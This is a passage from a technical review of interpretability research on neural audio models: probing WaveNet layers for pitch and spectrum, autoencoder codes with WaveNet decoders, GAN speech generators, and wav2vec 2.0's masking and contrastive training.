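- the energy in each of 20 equal frequency bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz, in decibels;
- the spectrogram, once with 4-millisecond windows, which show fast events, and once with 32-millisecond windows, which separate the harmonics of the voice.

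For F0 and band energy, the score is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all moments by estimated value and by measured value, then compares the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical. The score doesn't measure the size of the F0 errors in hertz. Hua doesn't say how the F0 scores treat sounds such as [s], which have no F0. If these sounds were ranked using a placeholder value, part of the correlation would come from telling voiced sounds from unvoiced ones, which is easier than estimating F0.

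### Pitch at layer 7, and again at layer 15

A reliable estimate of F0 takes at least two periods of the wave. In a voice at 200 Hz, typical of a woman, one period lasts 80 samples and two last 160. In the first block, layer $n$ covers $2^n$ samples, and $\log_2 160$ is about 7.3, so Hua expected pitch to appear no earlier than about layer 7. (Strictly, with dilation 1 in layer 1, layer 7 covers 128 samples and layer 8 is the first to contain both periods.)

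The correlation with F0 rose sharply near layer 7 for all four speakers and then levelled off. For the man with the lowest voice, it levelled off one layer later than for the others. That fits the arithmetic well, because two periods at 100 Hz take 320 samples, which would need one more doubling of the receptive field. The correlation then rose again, reaching a higher plateau between layers 15 and 17 and peaking at around 0.9.

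Hua takes the early rise as a sign that pitch estimation is important to the network, since the rise comes almost as early as the receptive fields allow. But a WaveNet with random weights has the same receptive fields, so if pitch can be read from its activations at all, it should also appear around layer 7 or 8. The position of the first rise therefore mainly confirms that the regression is measuring something that needs two periods.

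The second rise is better evidence. Between layers 10 and 17 the receptive field grows only 12%, from 1,024 samples to 1,151, so extra sound can't explain much of the improvement. Something in those layers makes the pitch easier to recover with a weighted sum. Hua adds that the dilations of layers 15 to 17 correspond to frequencies of 125 to 500 Hz, the range of the first one or two harmonics of a voice. The match is looser than this suggests, because if layer 1 has dilation 1, these layers compare points 16, 32 and 64 samples apart, which are the periods of waves at 1,000, 500 and 250 Hz.

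### Spectrum, waveform and single units

For bands below 1,000 Hz, the correlation with energy was above 0.9 in every layer except the first few. For bands above 1,000 Hz, it started low and climbed in steps, often in the middle of a block, around layers 15, 25 and 35. Hua found it unclear why. Most of the information that distinguishes speech sounds is above 1,000 Hz. Of the three spectral peaks of the vowel in "had" mentioned earlier, only the first is below 1,000 Hz, and the second formant's movement, a clue to whether a consonant is [b] or [d], is mostly above it. One possible reason for the difference between the bands is that low frequencies hold most of the energy of voiced speech, so a network that has to predict the next sample gains most from getting those right first. Hua didn't test this.

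The regression produced recognisable spectrograms from the 64 activations of layer 25. The long-window spectrogram preserved the first five or six harmonics of the voice, and the short-window one showed some of the individual pulses of the vocal folds, though both were too smooth at high frequencies. A single layer therefore contains information about both slow and fast changes in the sound.

After the first few layers, a single layer predicted the next waveform sample only about as well as a standard linear formula that uses the previous 512 samples, and the upper layers did worse. A regression on all the layers together came within 2 decibels of the network's own prediction. Hua suggests that the layers turn the waveform into something more abstract and that each contributes different information. The second point follows partly from the network's design, because the skip connections form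 the prediction from a sum over all the layers.

Hua also looked at individual units and concluded that there was as yet no evidence that each had an interpretable meaning. The regression weights that turned layer 25 into a spectrum at first resembled the wave-shaped weights of the cepstrum, a compact summary of the spectrum that speech engineers had used for decades. A true match would have meant that each unit stood for one degree of detail in the spectrum, from its overall tilt to its fine ripples, but Hua checked more closely and found that the weights were not made of regular waves. The result is narrow because Hua compared only one layer's weights with one known scheme and did not search for the sounds that activate each unit, a method covered in a later section.

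### Fast and slow components

The steps in the middle of blocks led Hua to a theory of how the network works. Hua first split every activation over time into a slow part, which changes at rates below 80 Hz, and a fast part above that. The fast part contains the vibration of the voice itself, which is nearly always faster than 80 Hz, and the slow part contains the value of F0, which drifts up and down over a sentence.

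Singular value decomposition then gives, for each layer, the independent directions in which its 64 activations vary, in order of size. A long tail of sizes means that the layer varies in many ways at once, rather than almost entirely along a few directions. The slow part had its longest tails near the ends of blocks, at layers 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The fast part had them, less clearly, near the middles, at layers 5, 15, 25 and 35. Hua proposes that WaveNet analyses the rapidly changing signal in the middle of each block and stores the results in slowly changing activations at the end, repeating this five times.

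The other results are consistent with this, since the second rise in F0 and the steps in high-frequency energy also come around the middle of a block. However, they are not independent confirmations, because all of these results follow the same ten-layer cycle of dilations. Layers in the middle of a block compare points about a millisecond or two apart, while those at the end compare points 16 to 32 milliseconds apart. That difference alone could favour fast variation in the middle and slow variation at the end, so an untrained WaveNet might show the same alternation. Hua's paper does not compare trained and untrained models, so the pattern may come from training or from the dilation schedule.

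### Does WaveNet "explicitly" extract pitch?

To test the theory, Hua computed the correlation between log F0 and each of the filter and gate terms, $W_f * x$ and $W_g * x$, before they go through tanh and the sigmoid. The highest correlation was above 0.8 for both speakers whose results the paper shows. Hua concludes in the abstract that WaveNet "explicitly performs pitch extraction" although it is trained only to predict the next sample.

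This correlation is more informative than the earlier ones. In those tests the researcher chose the weights $w$ to fit F0, so the regression might have assembled a pitch signal from pieces that the network never combines. A filter term is a sum that the network computes with its own weights and then uses in its next step. If one of those sums rises and falls with F0, the network has combined the pieces itself. The result is also in some tension with the remark that single units have no known meaning, since a filter term that follows pitch with a correlation of 0.8 is close to being an interpretable unit.

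Hua reports the best term out of many, though. Hua's plots show 64 filter terms and 64 gate terms in each layer, so the 50 layers offer 6,400 candidates per speaker. Luck alone can't explain the result. Even if twenty sentences contained only 100 independent values of pitch, the best of 6,400 random signals would rarely get above 0.4. But we can learn little from the maximum about how common such terms are or how the network as a whole handles pitch.

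McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, examined another sound generator, RAVE, a music synthesiser that compresses sound into a short code and rebuilds the waveform from it. They measured how strongly every neuron in the rebuilding half correlated with pitch, tempo and two properties of the spectrum, then repeated the measurement with shuffled labels to estimate what would occur by chance. In the model trained and tested on one pop singer's voice, the best neuron had a correlation of 0.51 with pitch, while the average was 0.15, against a chance threshold of 0.09. Reporting only the best neuron would have greatly overstated how strongly a typical neuron correlated with pitch.

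McCallum and Grierson also found that few neurons were specific to one property. Across their natural recordings, 59% of the neurons exceeded the chance threshold for both pitch and tempo, and 73% did so for at least three of the four properties. They warn that a neuron that correlates with pitch may be following another property that varies with it. In speech, people who raise their pitch also tend to get louder, and the balance of their spectrum changes, so a regression can recover a fair amount about F0 from a spectrum too coarse to show the harmonics. Hua had already found that WaveNet's layers contain band energy. A filter term that follows energy in the right bands would also correlate with F0, perhaps quite strongly for a single speaker who reads sentences in a steady style.

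The missing control with an untrained network matters here too, because without it one can't tell how much of the 0.9 is due to training. No weighted sum of raw samples can give the pitch at every moment, since the samples swing up and down within each period while the pitch stays the same, so some nonlinear step has to come first. The gates provide nonlinear steps even when the weights are random, and a regression on 64 random nonlinear signals might already do fairly well. McCallum and Grierson's shuffled labels would not help with this, because they only rule out coincidence, and a random network's correlation with pitch would not be a coincidence.

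Hua never changed an activation, so the study can't show that the prediction depends on the pitch signal. A filter term can follow F0 perfectly and still have no effect, for instance if its gate is nearly closed or the weights applied to its output are close to zero. The signal probably has some effect, since training is unlikely to produce a signal that the rest of the network doesn't use, but Hua didn't measure that effect.

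### How WaveNets behave outside their pitch range

WaveNets that receive F0 as an input provide some indirect evidence about what "pitch extraction" could mean. In *Quasi-Periodic WaveNet*, Wu, Hayashi and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on pure tones between 80 and 400 Hz. They then gave each network a new F0 value and enough of a tone at that frequency to fill its receptive field, and the network had to continue the tone. A full-size WaveNet with 30 layers did this almost perfectly within the training range. But when given a 20 Hz tone, which is below that range, it produced a very clean tone at 120 Hz.

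The network's receptive field held nearly three periods of the 20 Hz tone, and its F0 input gave the correct frequency. A general procedure that measures the period and repeats it would have continued at 20 Hz, but this WaveNet apparently reverted to the kind of tone in its training data. When Wu and colleagues made the dilations proportional to the period, a much smaller network continued the 20 Hz tone correctly.

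This doesn't refute Hua, because a network that gets F0 as an input has less need to compute it from the wave, and a 20 Hz tone is far below any normal voice. A network could also track pitch well within one speaker's range and fail outside it. But Hua tested each network only on the speaker it was trained on, so the "pitch extraction" may work over a much narrower range than a pitch tracker does.

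Hua's network is small, which is another reason for caution. It has 64 units per layer and about 820,000 weights in its filters and gates. The full-size WaveNet that Wu and colleagues used for speech has 512 channels per layer and 44 million parameters. Hua expected larger layers to allow sharper spectrograms. It is unknown whether they would also make the pitch signal clearer or spread it over more units.

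### Later work, and what would settle the question

No one appears to have published a replication of Hua's study on WaveNet itself, or an extension of it. In October 2026, McCallum and Grierson still described generative audio models as largely unexamined, and their references do not include Hua's paper. Their own study is the closest parallel, and it too leaves open whether the correlations reflect a function. They call for ablation, which means disabling the neurons in question, to find out.

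Beguš and Zhou came closer to a causal account with a different kind of generator, which turns random numbers into speech. They measured F0 in 25 generated sounds and in the activations of the last four layers before the output. The correlation was 0.85 in the last layer and dropped steeply between the later two layers and the earlier two. The high figure is not surprising, because a layer that close to the output resembles the finished waveform. But they also changed the numbers that the network started from and followed the effects through its layers, which Hua's study did not do.

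For WaveNet, the easiest test is to repeat Hua's regressions on the same network with random weights. Training contributes little to the result if F0 still reaches 0.85 or so, but accounts for most of it if F0 stays near 0.4. The same comparison would show whether the alternation between fast and slow components is learned. The best filter term also needs a fairer test, in which the researcher picks it using one set of sentences and reports its correlation on another.

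Separating pitch from loudness and spectral balance requires recordings in which only the pitch differs. Speech engineers can make these with a vocoder, a program that splits speech into F0 and a spectral envelope and puts it back together. Wu and colleagues used one to multiply the F0 of real sentences by factors from one half to two while keeping the spectral features the same. If Hua's filter terms follow the altered F0, they respond to pitch, but if they hardly change, they were following something else. Pure tones would be easier to make, but they can overstate how well a network represents pitch in natural sound. In RAVE, a linear probe explained 99% of the variation in pitch for synthetic tones and only 27% for natural recordings.

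None of this would show that WaveNet uses the pitch signal, which takes an intervention. The regression itself suggests one. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations,

$$a'_t = a_t + \frac{c}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

raises the estimate of log F0 by exactly $c$. With $c = \ln 1.1$, about 0.095, activations that stood for 200 Hz now stand for 220 Hz, and the period should shrink from 80 samples to about 73. The researcher would apply this edit at layer 17, say, and let the network generate sound. The edit has to stay in place for more than 320 milliseconds, because until then the receptive field still contains samples from before it, with the old pitch. Since the babble has an intonation of its own, the test also needs many runs, with and without the edit, and a third set with a random change of the same size.

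If the voice's pitch rises by about 10% under the edit but not under the random change, the network uses this signal to set its pitch. If the pitch doesn't change, the answer is less clear, because the other layers also send their own information about the period to the output through their skip connections and could make up for the edit. The researcher would then have to change the pitch signal in every layer that contains it and check that the network still produces speech.

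## Codes learned alongside a sound-generating network

Hua had to search 50 layers of WaveNet for pitch because nothing in the design determines where pitch information ends up. Other researchers changed the design by building autoencoders, in which an encoder turns a recording into a short code and a decoder turns the code back into a recording. Information about the sound has to pass through the code, where researchers can inspect it. In three well-known cases the decoder is a WaveNet.

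### A division of labour

Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*, gave their decoder three sources of information. It receives the previous samples, as any WaveNet does, the identity of the speaker, and the code, typically one vector every 20 or 40 milliseconds. From these it predicts the next sample,

$$p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\,s,\,c),$$

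where $s$ is the speaker and $c$ the code.

The code uses far fewer bits than the waveform. In one version, the encoder produces 50 vectors a second, each one of 16,384 possibilities (14 bits), for a total of 700 bits per second. A waveform with 256 levels and 16,000 samples a second takes 128,000 bits per second. For a 300-millisecond "ba", the code is 210 bits and the waveform is 38,400 bits.

Training favours whatever use of those bits most improves the prediction. Midway through the vowel, the decoder can continue it for a while from past samples alone, but during the silent closure before the vowel, past samples give little information about which vowel will follow. The encoder has access to the sound just ahead, so bits that identify the coming speech sound improve the prediction more than bits that repeat the pitch. Fifty vectors a second are also too few to trace each vibration of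 the vocal folds, but enough to follow a sequence of speech sounds.

Chorowski and colleagues tested parts of this argument by changing what the decoder receives. When its receptive field was shorter than about 10 milliseconds, a classifier could identify the speaker's gender from the code nearly 80% of the time and the phoneme 55% of the time. With longer receptive fields, gender accuracy fell to about 60%, and phoneme accuracy peaked near 65%, at around 125 milliseconds. The decoder received the speaker's identity in both cases, so gender accuracy probably reflects finer details of the voice, which a decoder with a very short receptive field has to get from the code. Removing the speaker input lowered phoneme accuracy by 3 percentage points, which is consistent with the code then using some of its capacity for the voice.

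### When the decoder ignores the code

A decoder that can do everything by itself has no use for a code. The problem is easiest to see in a variational autoencoder, where the encoder outputs a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over codes $z$, and training charges for every bit of information the code contains. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=\log p(x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

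KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are the same. The distribution $p(z)$ is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the recording. Suppose the WaveNet can reach the best possible $\log p(x)$ from past samples alone. Using the code can't raise that term, but it adds a KL penalty whenever the encoder's $q(z\mid x)$ differs from the exact posterior, $p(z\mid x)$. If the code carries no information about the recording, both equal $p(z)$ and the penalty is zero. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

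*Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) explains the same thing in terms of compression, arguing that training uses the code only if a code plus a remainder is an efficient way to transmit the recording. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) concludes that, in the ordinary setup, the decoder's capacity has to be limited enough that it needs the code. A real WaveNet with a memory of a few hundred milliseconds is limited, but that alone doesn't guarantee a useful code.

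The opposite failure is just as bad for interpretation. Chorowski and colleagues warn that without a bottleneck, the model tends to pass future samples through the code verbatim, which makes the code only another copy of the waveform.

### Musical notes, where pitch stays in the code

In *Neural Audio Synthesis of Musical Notes with WaveNet Autoencoders* (2017), Engel, Resnick and colleagues built NSynth, a collection of 306,043 single notes from 1,006 instruments, each four seconds long. They had found the variational approach less effective, so their encoder produces a deterministic code, and training does not penalize the amount of information in it. The decoder could have ignored the code but learned to use it. Their preferred version uses 16 numbers for every 32 milliseconds, which reduces the 64,000 samples of a note to 2,000 numbers.

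From a slightly smaller code of 1,984 numbers, a linear classifier identified the exact pitch of 58.1% of held-out notes, out of up to 88 pitches. Its most common mistake was an octave error. When Engel and colleagues trained the model with the pitch as an extra input, this accuracy fell to 40.5%. The code had lost some of the pitch information that the decoder could now get from the extra input, though far from all of it. In a simpler autoencoder that they trained on spectrograms, the drop was larger with a smaller code. Pitch accuracy fell from 63.8% to 55.2% with a code of 1,984 numbers, and from 59.8% to 15.2% with a code of 64.

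The codes retain pitch for two reasons, despite the argument that a WaveNet can recover it from past samples. Each NSynth note holds one pitch, so pitch changes as slowly as anything else in the sound. The decoder also starts from silence, so at first it has no past samples to take the pitch from.

Reconstructions give a better idea of how much pitch information the decoder gets from the code. A separate deep classifier recognised the pitch of 91.6% of original notes and 79.6% of the WaveNet's reconstructions. Without a pitch input, a decoder that starts from silence can only get the right pitch from the code. The 79.6% is well above the 58.1% achieved with a weighted sum of the code, which suggests that a weighted sum can't extract some of the pitch information. However, the two classifiers are too different for a strict comparison.

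The code also contains information about timbre, the tone colour that distinguishes a flute from an organ on the same note. The deep classifier recognised labels such as "bright" or "percussive" almost as well in the reconstructions (88.9%) as in the originals (90.1%). Averaging the codes of a bass and a flute and decoding the result produced one blended note, whereas averaging the recordings produced the sound of two instruments at once. The codes also rise and fall with the loudness of the note.

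The code doesn't represent any of these properties separately. Notes from one instrument have similar codes within a register, such as its low notes, but different codes across registers, so the code mixes pitch and timbre. Engel and colleagues tried to hold the code fixed and change the pitch through the pitch input, but at first this failed because their models had learned not to use that input. The successful demonstration they report used the spectrogram autoencoder, not the WaveNet.

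### Vector quantisation, step by step

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, narrowed the code in a different way, by allowing only a fixed list of vectors. Their model, the VQ-VAE, holds a table of $K$ vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, called a codebook. The encoder outputs a vector $z$, and the model replaces it with the nearest entry:

$$k=\arg\min_j \lVert z-e_j\rVert^2 .$$

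If a codebook has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.3), the squared distances from the output to the entries are 0.13, 1.13 and 4.93. The first entry is closest, so the model passes (1, 0) to the decoder. It discards the difference between (0.8, 0.3) and (1, 0), so the whole code for that moment is the entry's number, 1.

Picking the nearest entry is a jump, and training by small adjustments needs slopes. The model therefore works out how the decoder's input (1, 0) should change to improve the prediction, and applies that correction directly to the encoder's output, as if the replacement had never happened. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that the resulting corrections are biased but effective. The full loss to minimise has three terms:

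$$L=-\log p(x\mid e_k)+\lVert \mathrm{sg}[z]-e_k\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert z-\mathrm{sg}[e_k]\rVert^2 ,$$

where sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term improves the reconstruction. The second moves the codebook entry (1, 0) towards (0.8, 0.3), and the third, with $\beta=0.25$, pulls the encoder's output towards (1, 0) so that it doesn't drift away from the codebook.

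This design also removes the incentive for posterior collapse. The encoder puts all its probability on one entry, while the fixed prior gives each entry a probability of $1/K$. The KL penalty is therefore always $\log K$, even if the code carries no information about the audio.

Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on 109 speakers, with 512 codebook entries and one code for every 64 audio samples. The reconstructions kept the original words but changed the waveform and prosody. When they decoded one person's codes with another person's identity, the voice changed but the words stayed the same. This intervention shows that the decoder takes the words from the code and the voice largely from the speaker input. However, the evidence is a set of audio examples, without a measured success rate.

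"Neural Discrete Representation Learning" measures how codes relate to phonemes in a model with 128 codebook entries and 25 codes a second. Each entry was assigned to the phoneme it most often coincided with, out of 41, and this labelling was right 49.3% of the time. Always guessing the most common phoneme would be right 7.2% of the time. The model was trained without phoneme labels, and the assignment is about as simple as a probe can be. Accuracy may be limited partly because the meaning of an entry can depend on the entries before it, which a fixed assignment can't capture.

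### Three bottlenecks compared

Chorowski and colleagues trained the same kind of model with each of three bottlenecks and compared the information that passed through them. They trained classifiers at four points, from the encoder's output to the signal that enters the WaveNet.

| Bottleneck | How it limits the code | Phoneme information | Speaker information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain narrowing | Reduces 768 numbers to, for example, 64 | Keeps most | Keeps most |
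| Variational | Adds noise and charges for information | Loses more than quantisation does | Loses part |
| Quantised | Allows only codebook entries | Close to plain narrowing at higher bit rates | Loses almost all |

Before the bottleneck, all three models gave over 70% accuracy on phonemes. After it, plain narrowing and quantisation still gave 50% to 60%. After quantisation, accuracy was close to 0% on speaker identity and close to 50%, or chance, on gender. Most of this drop in accuracy happened in the step that replaces a vector with its nearest codebook entry.

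Chorowski and colleagues used large classifiers, with 2,048 hidden units, and scored them on the data they were trained on. This inflates the phoneme figures but strengthens the finding about speakers, because even classifiers large enough to memorise their examples failed to identify the speaker.

A second test predicted phonemes in held-out recordings using only the identity of the codebook entry. Assigning each entry to one phoneme gave 58.6% accuracy with 256 entries and 64.5% with 32,768. Always guessing silence gave 16%, and a network with the same encoder design, trained on phoneme labels, gave 80%. The 58.6% result beat the trivial guess by 42.6 points, nearly the same margin as the earlier 49.3% result, which beat its own trivial guess by 42.1 points.

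The best codebook therefore has about 800 entries for each phoneme. Chorowski and colleagues concede that it is impractical to assign a separate meaning to each of so many entries. Some are easy to name (one coincided consistently with the burst of a [t] in their example), but the entries in a large codebook don't as a whole correspond one-to-one with speech sounds.

The phonetic content came from the encoder's input as well as the bottleneck. The encoder received a compact summary of the spectrum, designed for speech recognisers, that mostly discards pitch. With 256 entries and no further help, this version reached 52.5% accuracy, against 37.6% for an encoder that received raw sound. So these codes lack pitch mainly because of the input the researchers chose.

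They also added a training rule that randomly replaces some code vectors with a neighbour, so that each vector has to remain useful a moment earlier or later. At 50 codes a second, this raised accuracy from 46.5% to 56.1%. They also tried a more direct way to make the code change slowly, penalising differences between successive vectors, but the model then output the same code all the time. The slow phonetic content was therefore partly a result of how they designed the training.

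Discarding pitch is a disadvantage in Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words. In a test of identifying which of two near-identical snippets a third one matches, quantisation lowered the error rate across speakers from 9.1% to 8.9% in English and from 11.9% to 11.3% in French, but raised it from 11.0% to 11.9% in Mandarin. The Mandarin model was trained on only about 2.4 hours of speech, compared with 45 for English, so the language may not be the only cause.

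### What the codes imply about WaveNet's own layers

All the measurements on speech and music codes come from points before the WaveNet decoder, so they describe the encoder and don't show that any layer of the decoder contains phonemes. A decoder could turn code 11 into the burst of a [t] by learning to associate the code with a waveform, without any internal category that resembles [t].

They give indirect evidence about what a WaveNet can do without the code. If the code contains no pitch and the decoder still produces a steady voice, then the decoder must continue the pitch from past samples. The change at a receptive field of 10 milliseconds fits this, because Hua assumed that estimating pitch takes at least two periods, and two periods of a 200 Hz voice last 10 milliseconds. Unlike Hua's correlations, this is evidence about what information the decoder uses, but it doesn't identify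 the activations involved. To find them, a researcher could repeat Hua's regressions inside one of these decoders and compare the results with and without the code, which none of the three autoencoder papers does.

### Generators without an encoder

Beguš and Zhou examined the layers of sound generators trained as part of generative adversarial networks. In this setup, a second network learns to tell the generator's output from real recordings, and the generator learns to make that harder. The generator turns 100 random numbers into 16,384 samples all at once. Unlike WaveNet, it doesn't generate each sample from earlier ones, so results about its layers don't transfer to WaveNet.

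A layer of this generator has up to 512 lists of activations over time, called feature maps. One map alone is erratic and may respond to different properties in different outputs. Beguš and Zhou average all the maps in a layer, which leaves a single curve over time, and then treat that curve as a recording and measure its pitch and loudness with ordinary phonetics software. In 30 outputs from a network that had learned to generate words, they compared these measurements with those of the finished sound:

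| Layer | Time points | Highest frequency it can trace | Correlation, loudness | Correlation, F0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 31 Hz | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 256 | 125 Hz | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 500 Hz | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 2,000 Hz | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Beguš and Zhou conclude that the generator produces the loudness contour first and adds pitch later. Much of this follows from the need for at least two samples per cycle to represent a vibration. Layer 1 has too few samples to trace the vibration of any voice, and layer 2 has enough only for a very low one. Beguš and Zhou acknowledge that the early layers may still contain pitch as an abstract value, which the averaging method would not detect.

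Beguš generated sounds from a network trained on syllables such as "pa" and "spa", marked which ones contained an [s], and used regression to find which of the network's 100 random input numbers predicted it. The regression identified seven candidates. One of them, the eleventh input, normally lies between −1 and 1. Setting it to −15 put an [s] in 87% of outputs, and setting it to −25 put one in 96%. Beguš and Zhou later changed this number in steps, held the other 99 fixed, and followed the effect through the layers. Four spikes grew in the first layer, became a rough patch of noise in the next two, and lined up with the hiss of the [s] in the fourth.

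This shows that the number controls the [s] and that the spikes change with the number, but not that the spikes produce the [s]. Testing that would require deleting the four spikes and checking whether the [s] disappears. The values of −15 and −25 are also far outside the training range, which is a common risk with interventions.

The method extends to reduplication, the copying of a syllable. Another version of the network adds a classifier that must recover a two-way code from the generated sound, which trains the generator to make the two settings audibly different. After training on 996 unpaired plain and reduplicated words, one setting produced plain words 98% of the time and the other produced reduplicated words 87% of the time. The network even reduplicated words beginning with [s], which appeared in the training data only in plain form. In the layers, however, the effect was less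 clear than for [s].

*Interpreting Intermediate Convolutional Layers in Unsupervised Acoustic Word Classification* (Beguš and Zhou, 2021) applies the same averaging method to the added classifier. It compares the [s] of "ask" with the "sh" of "wash" in 120 recordings. In the first layer, the two sounds gave curves of different shapes. In the fourth, the shapes no longer differed significantly, but the average levels did. A test that looked only for waveform-like patterns would therefore have missed the distinction in the fourth layer.

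### Audio decoders in 2026

Current systems still divide the work between code and decoder. *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling* (2026) describes the code as a scaffold from which the decoder generates one of many waveforms that would sound right. It also points out that before learned codes existed, the mel spectrogram served as the code, and networks such as WaveNet generated the waveform.

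The mixing of properties that Engel and colleagues found also appears in the decoder's layers. McCallum and Grierson examined RAVE and the decoder of EnCodec, a network that compresses general audio. In both, brightness (the balance of high and low frequencies) was easier to read than pitch. In RAVE, a nonlinear probe explained 38% of the variation in the pitch of natural recordings, 11 percentage points more than a linear one. This fits the guess that a weighted sum missed part of the pitch in NSynth codes, but it isn't a general rule, because the nonlinear probe added almost nothing for EnCodec. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) related directions in the codes of EnCodec and similar models to pitch, loudness and timbre.

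Beguš and Zhou's proposed sequence, with loudness early and pitch late, has less support. In RAVE, a probe on a whole layer predicted pitch best in the middle of the decoder, while single neurons tracked it most closely near the two ends. McCallum and Grierson suggest that the middle layers spread pitch over many neurons and the late ones concentrate it in a few. The two studies are compatible, because an averaged curve shows pitch only as a vibration, whereas a probe can also detect pitch encoded as a value. But given the newer result, it is unsafe to conclude from the averaged curves that early layers lack pitch information.

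The expectation that a narrow code would become phonetic by itself has held up worst. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026) describes Mimi, a speech codec that outputs 12.5 code vectors a second. Mimi's designers trained its first codebook to match the representations of WavLM, a relative of wav2vec 2.0, rather than relying on reconstruction to give that codebook linguistic content.

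## How wav2vec 2.0 changes speech from layer to layer

Like WavLM, the source of Mimi's linguistic content, wav2vec 2.0 is not trained to reconstruct sound waves. It has no decoder and no single code through which all the information must pass, so researchers compare its layers with one another and with known properties of speech. The results depend heavily on what the top layer is trained to match.

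### From samples to frames

The waveform first enters a convolutional encoder, which has seven layers of 512 units. Like a WaveNet layer, each of these layers combines vectors from nearby moments. But it then moves ahead by more than one step (the stride) before it computes the next output, so it puts out fewer vectors than it takes in. The widths and strides that Baevski and colleagues chose add up as follows:

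| Layer | Inputs combined | Stride | Samples covered by one output | Samples between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 160 | 80 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 240 | 160 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 400 | 320 |

The last row gives frames that are 25 milliseconds long and start 20 milliseconds apart. One second of sound becomes 49 vectors, and the transient at the release of a [b] falls within one or two of them.

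These vectors then go through the main layers, which form a Transformer. Each layer uses an operation called attention, which computes a weighted average over the whole recording for every frame $t$:

$$o_t=\sum_s a_{t,s}\,Vx_s .$$

Here $x_s$ is the incoming vector for frame $s$, $V$ is a matrix of learned weights, and the numbers $a_{t,s}$ are positive, add up to 1, and depend on how well the vectors for $t$ and $s$ match. The smaller model computes eight such averages in parallel in each layer. A small network then processes each frame separately. As in WaveNet, a residual connection adds the layer's input to its result. Attention by itself ignores the order of the frames, so a convolution that spans 128 frames adds information about relative position before the first layer.

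### Hidden frames and their targets

During training, the program picks 6.5% of the frames at random and masks ten consecutive frames starting from each one. A frame stays visible only if neither it nor any of the nine frames before it was picked. The probability of this is $0.935^{10}$, or about 0.51, so the mask covers roughly half the recording. The program replaces every masked frame with the same learned vector before passing the sequence to the Transformer. When Baevski and colleagues masked single frames instead of longer spans, the task became trivial and the resulting speech recogniser was poor.

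The targets come from the convolutional encoder's output before masking. A quantisation module has two codebooks of 320 entries each and picks one entry from each, which allows 102,400 combinations. It gives every entry a score, adds random noise and picks the highest in each codebook, whereas the VQ-VAE described earlier picks the nearest entry. The module then joins the two chosen entries and passes them through one more set of weights to produce the target $q_t$. A second term in the loss is lower when the network uses all the entries about equally often.

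Quantising the targets makes the training task harder but improves speech recognition. In a reduced version of the experiment, the network picked the right target 62% of the time with quantised targets and 78% of the time with continuous ones. After fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed speech, its word error rate was 7.97% with quantised targets and 8.58% with continuous ones. Baevski and colleagues explain that a continuous target contains details of the speaker and the background, which help the network identify the target but don't help it recognise speech. Quantising the Transformer's input as well raised the error rate to 12.18%, because the network lost detail that it could have used as context.

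The codes partly correspond to phonemes. Baevski and colleagues ran the larger model, without fine-tuning, on the TIMIT recordings and counted how often each code coincided with each of 39 phoneme classes. Many codes occurred mostly with one class. Silence, which makes up 22% of the recordings, was spread over many codes. Baevski and colleagues plotted the results but gave no overall score, so these codes can't be compared with the VQ-VAE's 49.3%.

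### One target among distractors

For a masked frame $t$, the Transformer's output $c_t$ has to be more similar to the true target $q_t$ than to the 100 decoys, or distractors. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q\in Q_t}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,\tilde q)/\kappa)},$$

where $Q_t$ contains the target and the distractors, sim is the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles), and $\kappa$ is 0.1.

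Suppose the hidden frame is in the vowel of "ba" and there are only three distractors, from another vowel, an [m] and an [s]. The output's similarity is 0.8 to the target, 0.6 to the other vowel, 0.2 to the [m] and −0.1 to the [s]. Dividing by 0.1 gives 8, 6, 2 and −1, and the exponentials are about 2,981, 403, 7.4 and 0.4. The target's share of the total is 0.88, so the loss is 0.13. If the similarities to the two vowels were swapped, the target's share would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13. In both cases, nearly all of the loss comes from the other vowel, and the [s] has almost no effect.

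The distractors come from other masked frames, and a vowel lasts several frames, so some distractors may belong to the same vowel as the target or to the same word spoken again a few seconds later. Knowing the phoneme would rule out most distractors but not those. To rule those out, the output also needs some acoustic detail about the particular frame.

### Forerunners and HuBERT

Contrastive predictive coding, published in 2018, used a similar loss to predict later sound from earlier sound. Its network summarised the sound so far and had to distinguish the vector for a moment slightly ahead from vectors taken from elsewhere. Wav2vec, published in 2019, applied this idea to pre-training for speech recognition, and vq-wav2vec added codes, which it learned in a separate first step. Wav2vec 2.0 learns the codes and the Transformer together and can use the sound on both sides of a gap. Baevski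 and colleagues list phoneme error rates on the TIMIT test set of 14.7% for wav2vec, 11.6% for vq-wav2vec and 8.3% for wav2vec 2.0, although differences in model size may explain part of the improvement.

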